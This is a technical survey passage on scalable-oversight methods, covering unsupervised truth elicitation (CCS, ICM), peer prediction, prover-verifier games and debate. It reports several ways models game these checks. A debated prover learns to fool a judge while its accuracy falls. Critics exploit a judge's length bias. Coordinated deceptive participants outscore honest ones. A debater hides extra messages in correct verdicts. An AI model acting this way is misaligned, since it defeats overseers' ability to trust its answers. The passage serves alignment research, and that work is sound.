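The probe in the last row answers "Yes" to every question and has a perfect loss. Burns and colleagues rule it out before training by subtracting the average activation of all "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and doing the same for the "No" statements. The probe's score before the sigmoid then has the same average over both groups, so it can't be positive for every "Yes" and negative for every "No".

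Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the true labels. The datasets had equal numbers of each label. CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

Excluding constant answers still leaves a great many other solutions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the optimum. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the feature and 0 otherwise, and set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two terms become

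$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

The feature could be whether the question contains the word "banana". Subtracting the averages doesn't exclude such a feature, because that step removes only what all the statements in a group have in common. A second theorem shows that, for any probe, replacing $p$ with $1 - p$ for both statements of any chosen questions reverses the answers to those questions but doesn't change the total in a symmetrical version of the loss.

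The theorems show that such solutions exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can represent them or that training finds them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, two unsupervised methods simpler than CCS sorted the reviews by the added word and did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. CCS was run repeatedly, changing only the probe's starting values, and did the same in many of the runs. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert, and the methods learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

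In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues estimated a 70% chance that unsupervised methods based on consistency won't be directly helpful.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a requirement that the labels should also predict one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels $y_i$ for a set of examples $x_i$. It measures their mutual predictability with a pretrained model:

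$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)$$

The model reads the other examples with their labels and predicts the missing label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model recognizes, such as whether a solution is correct.

Giving every example the same label also scores well. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, all labeled "True". When the model predicts each label from the other 999, it might give "True" a probability of 0.99, so the log probabilities sum to about −10. If the correct labels follow a concept that is harder for the model to predict, and it gives each of them a probability of 0.8, the sum is lower, at about −223.

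Wen and colleagues therefore also check for contradictions. When comparing answers A and B, "A is better" and "B is better" must get opposite labels. In mathematics, two solutions with different final answers can't both be true. The mathematics rule prevents the search from labelling everything true, but it permits labelling everything false. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\, \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

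where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$ starts at 50.

At that setting, the penalty alone would often be too weak to prevent constant labels. If the 1,000 examples form 500 opposed pairs, labelling them all "True" creates 500 contradictions. The formula counts each contradiction twice, for a penalty of 1,000, but the score gains about 10,650 because constant labels are easier to predict. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing $U$ left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly.

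The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. If this label contradicts another, the search tries the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and takes the one with the highest score. It keeps the result if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it keeps the result with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in $U$ and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls over time. Accepting some decreases in $U$ early on helps the search escape bad starting labels.

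Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels and compared them with models trained on reference labels. The CCS column gives the best result from any layer.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging school mathematics solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) |

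Another task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on the true labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

The check for contradictions mattered most on Alpaca, where without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the check rarely had this effect and did only moderate damage.

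Wen and colleagues then used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and trained an assistant on its scores. A stronger reward model rated this assistant about the same on average as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The reward model trained on ICM's labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic had reported that the reward model trained on ICM's labels was more accurate.

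ICM can only find concepts that the pretrained model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing when the prompt was only to pick the better poem.

### How much coherence contributes

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much of ICM's success doesn't require its search. They showed the model a few examples with random labels, half true and half false. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. The random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples make the task clearer.

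Their best simple method used the model's predictions as examples for the next round of predictions and enforced consistency after each round. It recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Each prompt contained equal numbers of true and false labels, so the examples could not all carry the same label. This guard takes little effort, but it assumes that the real labels are roughly balanced.

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without true labels would not know when to stop the search. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA consistency check uses the answer key. It forces answers to share a label if they have the same label in the key, so one obviously false answer can reveal the labels of several difficult ones. ICM's excellent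 result on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence than its results on other datasets.

The unsupervised methods also gained less from larger training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, but most unsupervised methods did not improve. Some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy, although using one fixed set of labels prevented this.

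Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the missing supervision comes from pretraining. They define coherence as the joint probability of all the answers, which is calculated by having the model predict each answer from only the ones before it. They prove that the prior closest to the real distribution of answers gives this kind of method its best lower bound on worst-case accuracy. A pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that distribution. They caution that this doesn't make coherence the best method in practice.

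Joint probability doesn't rule out giving every example the same label either, though such a list loses probability on the first few labels, before any pattern is apparent. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a list in which every label is "True", whatever its length, and a probability of 0.8 to each correct label. The correct list of $n$ labels then has probability $0.8^n$, which falls below 1 in 1,000 once $n$ reaches 31, so the constant list scores higher from that point on.

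In their experiments, a small Llama model repeatedly answered 100 mathematics problems, using its own answers to some as examples for the others. Some early runs suffered mode collapse. Drawing half of the new answers from prompts with the original examples reduced the collapse, much as a KL penalty would. With the best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run, at about round 20, averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the true answers.

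### Peer prediction

Another approach rewards several raters for agreeing with each other. Suppose two raters judge whether statements are true, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Two raters who always answer "true" agree every time, so they earn more reward.

Economists have a remedy for this problem from peer prediction, a family of methods for eliciting honest answers without ground truth. When two raters answer many questions, the remedy is to subtract from their agreement score how often one rater's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. If half the statements are true, honest raters' answers to different questions match half the time.

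| Both raters | Match on the same question | Match across questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are right 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always answer "true" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The advantage of honesty shrinks when one answer is rare. If raters have accuracy $a$ and a fraction $b$ of the statements is true, the advantage is $2(2a-1)^2\, b(1-b)$. With $a = 0.9$ and 99% true statements, it is 0.013, so a rater who always gives the same answer loses very little.

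Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related score to language models' written answers, which seldom match word for word. A small "expert" model $j$ predicts one participant's answer $A_t$, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The second participant earns

$$\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)$$

If $A_s$ is the same for every question, the expert learns nothing from it, so the score is zero. For honest answers, the average score is the mutual information between $A_s$ and $A_t$. For the two 90% raters, this is 0.32 bits, which matches the table only by coincidence.

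The method's guarantee comes from the data processing inequality, which implies that a participant can't increase the information in its answer by altering it according to a fixed rule. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. But constant answers from all participants are also an equilibrium, though an uninformative one, because everyone scores zero and no one gains by changing alone. Games between a prover and a verifier have the same problem.

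The guarantee also assumes that all participants and experts begin with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large groups drawn from one population. It says that honesty is nearly optimal if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

$$16K \ln(K + N/\delta), \quad \text{where } K = (I_0 + L_0)/\epsilon$$

Here $I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, $L_0$ limits how much beliefs differ, $N$ is the number of possible answers, $\epsilon$ is the most that anyone could gain by lying, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $I_0 = L_0 = 1$, four possible answers, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee requires nearly 1,500 participants and nearly 1,500 experts. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the guarantee does not support its results.

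In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from a collection of about 37,000, with one copy instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth the size. They had already fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Training that model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy. Choosing the pairs by a 7-billion-parameter judge's ratings worked less well.

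Weak experts often do better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out the likely answer for itself, while a weak one depends on what the participant tells it, which makes misleading answers easier to detect. In a test on participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. An ordinary judge of the same size reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

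Most of the participants in the training experiment were honest. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert handled two deceivers correctly but gave mixed results with three. The theorems don't cover participants who coordinate their lies.

### Excluding constants and selecting truth

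An objective can exclude constant labels by rewarding labels that vary with the input, but it selects the truth only if it favours true labels over every other feature that varies. For example, two raters could ignore whether a statement is true and report whether it is longer than average. They would always match on the same statement and match half the time across statements, so they would score 0.50, compared with 0.32 for honest raters. The peer prediction theorems don't rule this out because they assume each participant has a single private answer, which it can report or alter but not replace with a different observation.

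A probe that detects length can have zero loss under Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Labelling the longer of two replies as better can also score well under Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), because the labels are consistent with each other and easy to predict from examples.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested which features such methods find in practice. They compared CCS and several other probes with prompting methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. When they added a statement that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and changing the tense by less than 2, probably because the models represent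 those features less prominently. On politicians' statements, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

Unbalanced data also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe, as they might be in a real search for sabotage. They then measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where chance is 50%. No method that learned from these commands exceeded 75%. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Its labels came from a much easier task, but they did specify truth as the property to detect.

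Adding such labels to CCS, or combining many probes, helped in some cases but not reliably. The methods also gave answers with about as much confidence on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had the true labels. A developer who used the methods to look for wrongdoing that people can't recognize would not have true labels, and might not learn of a failure until it caused harm.

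## Debate and proof games in which messages carry no information

When people cannot label a model's answers reliably, another option is to have a second model criticize them. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer before a weaker judge, and training rewards whichever one convinces the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, the first model traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library is installed, which a person can check without reading the rest of the code.

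Like peer prediction, debate has an uninformative equilibrium, in which the judge ignores the debaters and they have no reason to say anything useful.

### Babbling

In a Nash equilibrium, the usual kind, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, taking into account that the other (the follower) will see it and respond as well as possible.

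In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed an adviser whose interests differ from the listener's. The adviser knows a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message that the listener cannot check and that has no direct effect on either party's loss. The listener then chooses an action $a$. The listener's loss is $(a - \theta)^2$ and the adviser's is $(a - \theta - b)^2$, so the adviser wants the action to be $b$ higher than the listener does.

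What economists call a babbling equilibrium exists for every value of $b$. In it, the adviser sends messages unrelated to $\theta$, and the listener ignores them and chooses 1/2. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same game to test language models, the listener's average loss is then 1/12 and the adviser's is $1/12 + b^2$.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states Crawford and Sobel's theorem, which describes the other equilibria. In these, the adviser divides the range into intervals and reports only which one contains $\theta$. The maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number $N$ for which $2bN(N-1) < 1$.

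| Difference in interests, $b$ | Most intervals possible | Listener's loss in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 |

With $b = 0.1$, the adviser can report whether $\theta$ is above or below 0.3, and the listener then chooses 0.65 or 0.15 respectively. Both players prefer this to babbling, and the adviser's loss falls from 0.093 to 0.041. But neither player can bring about this outcome alone. For example, the adviser gains nothing by starting to report honestly if the listener ignores the reports.

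*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a training run that ends in babbling has converged to the wrong equilibrium, so a better optimizer won't help. A longer message won't help either, because $b$ alone limits how much the adviser can convey. Adding a second adviser may not help, since *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) notes that babbling remains an equilibrium when two advisers compete, because the listener can ignore both. Competition has more effect when misreporting lowers the advisers' payoffs, as it does when the listener can check some of what they report.

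### Prover-verifier games

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied which rules of play lead to messages that a listener can check. A trusted but limited verifier must answer a yes-or-no question $x$ whose true answer is $y$. A more powerful, untrusted prover sends it a message $z$ and always argues for "yes". If $p_v$ is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, the two losses are

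$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_v(y \mid x, z)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)\right]$$

The prover and verifier want the same thing when the true answer is "yes", but when it is "no", the prover tries to deceive the verifier. A good protocol is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

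Each player's strategy is the full set of weights in its network. The players can choose their strategies together or in either order, and they can do so before or after learning the instance, which is the particular question and its answer. This gives eight versions of the game:

| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
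|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, instance | Yes | No | Verifier may ignore the prover |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Prover floods the channel |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
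| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

A verifier that sees the instance before choosing its strategy can pick one that always outputs that instance's correct answer, ignoring both the message and the question. Something similar could happen in practice if the verifier is large enough to memorize its training examples.

If both players choose their strategies at the same time, before they see the instance, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is babbling, in which the messages carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem because neither player can adopt a protocol alone.

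Flooding is less obvious. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and "yes" is correct when it is 1. The prover can reveal the input or send a blank, but it cannot send a "1" when the input is 0. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the verifier's probability for "yes". A verifier that chooses second knows the prover's strategy and gives the correct probability for each message. If the prover reveals the input, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0 whenever the input is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover always sends a blank, the verifier gives 0.5 every time and the loss is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The prover therefore does best by conveying nothing. This depends on the logarithm. A prover rewarded with the verifier's average probability for "yes" would do equally well with any strategy, because that average is always 0.5.

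A verifier that commits first, before the instance appears, avoids all three problems. If it commits to accepting only valid proofs, the prover's best response is to supply one whenever one exists, so the verifier's loss is zero. If it commits to a rule that accepts some false proof, the prover will find and use that proof. If the rule rejects every proof of some true claim, the verifier gets that claim wrong. Either way its loss is above zero, so a verifier that anticipates the prover's response never chooses such a rule.

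The theorem assumes that the verifier can learn a sound and complete rule. It guarantees correct verdicts but not useful messages. A verifier that can solve the problem unaided has zero loss even if it never reads the proof, so researchers who want checkable proofs need a verifier too weak to solve the problem alone.

### Why gradient training can still work

Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained both networks with ordinary alternating updates, even though the simultaneous game allows babbling. They prove that these updates can reach the good protocol in the 0-or-1 problem if the prover initially sends every permitted message at least sometimes, the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and a regularizer keeps the verifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1. If the prover instead takes the verifier's reaction into account, gradient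 descent always ends with the prover sending blank messages.

For example, suppose the prover reveals each kind of input half the time and sends a blank otherwise. A blank then means "yes" with probability 0.5, while a proof means "yes" for certain. Ignoring the small effect of the regularizer, a prover that treats these probabilities as fixed lowers its loss by sending more proofs, at a rate of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ per unit of probability. But each extra proof also leaves fewer true cases among the blanks, so the remaining blanks are less likely to mean "yes". If the prover accounts for this effect, sending more proofs raises its loss at a rate of 0.31. Ordinary training avoids the trap because the prover's gradient leaves this effect out.

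They also took practical steps to keep the verifier from ignoring the prover. In the 0-or-1 task, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update. In a harder task, they first trained the prover to solve the problem itself so that its earliest messages would be related to the answer, but pretraining it fully made the results worse.

The harder task used images of 10 by 10 pixels, each containing a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to identify the colour but could look at only part of the image, and the prover suggested where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and tried to fool it, either by training the prover further or by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. The image results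 come from the best point in the best of four runs, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

### Separating correct answers from checkable ones

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others applied the game to school mathematics in 2024, using a prover that had to both find the answer and prove it. The trained prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called the difference a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) divide the work to avoid this tax. They train a solver to find correct answers, then keep it fixed. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form without changing the answer, while a "sneaky" translator writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. The verifier learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions.

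They define a prover as checkable if some verifier accepts all of its correct answers and rejects every incorrect solution that anyone could write. A prover that is always wrong meets this definition, because it has no correct answers to accept and the verifier can reject everything. Requiring the translator to keep the solver's answers rules out this degenerate case as long as the solver is sometimes right. When the verifier commits first, the equilibria of their game are exactly the outcomes in which the translator is faithful and its output is checkable.

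In tests on 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%, though they note that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy. The translator's accuracy mostly reflects the solver's, because it copied the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time. There is less evidence that the solutions became easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing false proofs, and the faithful translator's output became shorter and more structured, but no human readers tested it.

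### Prover-estimator debate

A debate can also become uninformative because nobody can locate the error. Suppose Alice argues that a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. If the number is the product of two huge primes, both debaters can use a fast test to learn that Alice is wrong, but neither can find the range that contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, has to challenge one range and will almost certainly choose the wrong one. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

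Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the error. In the current version, from July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice judges Bob's estimate for the current claim to be too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
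3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for which subclaims are true. The protocol draws a sample from it and works out whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If Alice chose "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier estimate. If she chose "too high", she earns the negative of that amount, and if she chose "about right", she earns nothing.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to debate next, and Bob's estimate for it becomes the one she can challenge.
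5. In the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim directly, and Alice earns or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. The stakes rise each round, so a late exposure outweighs any earlier losses. Alice also receives a small initial reward if an answer sampled from Bob's first estimate matches hers.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims for a main claim, which is true only if all ten are. One subclaim is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can defeat the argument without finding it by estimating that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates correctly imply that the main claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and objects that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero.

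In the theory, Alice commits to her strategy first, the same order that led to flooding in the prover-verifier game, but here she gains nothing by withholding information. If she never challenges Bob's estimates, he can contradict her answer without penalty and leave her with no payoff.

### Why stability matters for usefulness

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If all ten steps of a proof are true, he can still estimate that exactly one is false and give each step a 10% chance of being the false one. Each probability is off by only 0.1, but together they imply that the proof fails.

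Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption about the argument. They call a claim's decomposition $\rho$-stable if the main claim's truth value is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim's is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The ten-step proof has $\rho = 10$. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

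If Alice is honest, can answer all the subclaims and has a stable argument, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. If she is right only a fraction $P$ of the time, Bob can hold her to about

$$\frac{P}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ shrinks as Bob uses more computation. With $d = 3$, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step proof. The second reward is so small that training would struggle to detect it.

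Only the lower limit on an honest Alice's reward depends on stability. Bob's upper limit holds for any argument, so the researchers need stability for usefulness but not for safety. If Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob assigns low probabilities and the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. This resembles policy A, which is also safe because it discloses nothing. But in the game, Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold, so a developer can see that training has not succeeded, which a safety score alone would not show.

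The 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who then joined the paper found and corrected the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Its guarantees hold in the worst case, while those of prover-estimator debate hold only on average over questions.

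### Beth Barnes's objections

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She found the paper's title misleading and argued that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. It was always possible to reject everything that might be obfuscated, but her post asked how to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

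She saw two other ways forward. Obfuscation might rarely arise in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for anything they know. She thought counterexamples to this were easy to find but possibly uncommon. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when debaters could locate a flaw in an argument if it had one. People could then trust some long and fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

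Irving agreed with her and said that his team hoped to run more experiments with human participants and build datasets that probe for obfuscation. He thought most experiments since Barnes's had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau questioned whether the result was so minor, since many people who knew about obfuscation had not realized that it need only threaten completeness. He suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist, for instance by having debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another while the judge cannot see the proof.

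Barnes also observed that the stability condition seemed to exclude any proof that needs every step to be correct. The 2026 definition allows such proofs if $\rho$ is as large as the number of steps, but the rewards are tiny, so this helps little.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the two must be similar models and that Bob must also have access to Alice's context or reasoning. The guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. Irving also agreed that consistent biases in the human judge could break the method.

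### An experiment that failed to learn

These guarantees do not establish that training will find the right strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a good strategy by constructing one with gradient descent, but each step needs the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure. Their bound on Bob's computation also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues more generally that research on supervising stronger models should focus on what those models can learn.

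Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both players, the estimator and the prover. They used Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They trained the estimator with a Brier score loss on labels from stronger language models, which stood in for the human judge. After every fifth estimator update, they updated the prover using GRPO with a KL penalty.

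The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 with no clear trend, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed. Guan and Hou conclude that the players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or collapsed into uninformative equilibria. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training.

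Their data show more clearly that the models failed to learn than that they reached an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player responds as well as it can to the other. A prover that has barely changed from its starting point is no evidence of this, especially as the smallest model's run lasted at most 100 iterations and so included only about 20 prover updates. A learning rate that was too low, or rewards that were mostly noise, would produce the same result.

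The estimator's results are also hard to interpret because Guan and Hou do not report what share of the subclaims were true. An accuracy of 0.6 would mean that the estimator had picked up some information if half of the subclaims were true, but if 60% were true, it could get the same accuracy by calling every subclaim true. The transcript also cannot represent the whole run. An estimator that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 on every claim, so its score would not fluctuate.

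Several parts of the set-up could have prevented learning under any incentives. Subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the stronger models' verdicts gave the prover noisy rewards that were only weakly related to correctness. The estimator also minimized its own prediction error instead of the prover's payoff, so the experiment did not implement the zero-sum game in the theorem. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the models were small, the debates shallow and the subclaims incoherent. These limitations make it hard to accept their claim that the failure is structural rather than caused by scale or implementation.

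They suggest it would be better to make the judge's labels reliable first and then train the estimator alone on coherent subclaims, which would help separate the two explanations. If a well-trained estimator still could not beat a constant guess, the prover's subclaims would contain little it could use, whereas if it could, the original run had not trained it well enough.

### Debates that helped the judge

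Debate training has worked in a simpler game with stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results.

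Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. With a critic, the judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
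| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The higher peak recovers about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The longer-lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training.

The judge in this experiment was frozen, so it could not learn to ignore the debaters. It was also a language model that already responded to arguments, so training did not start from babbling. But a frozen judge can still give uninformative verdicts. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. If Bob always wins, Alice earns zero for right and wrong answers alike and gets no training signal. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, though it also kept Bob from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues believe that without such limits,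 debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge.

Messages can also be uninformative because the critic knows no more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate, without any training, with a format in which the judge heard only from the model defending its answer. The score in the table averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores badly.

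| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did much less checking once a critic joined the debate, tending to summarize its objections instead. Because these two differences occurred together and there were only five pairs, the experiment cannot show which matters more. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable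 difference, which fits the theory that a longer exchange does not by itself convey more information.

### Correct verdicts with hidden messages

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, the transcript can convey more than the answer to the question. In Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody asked about the cause.

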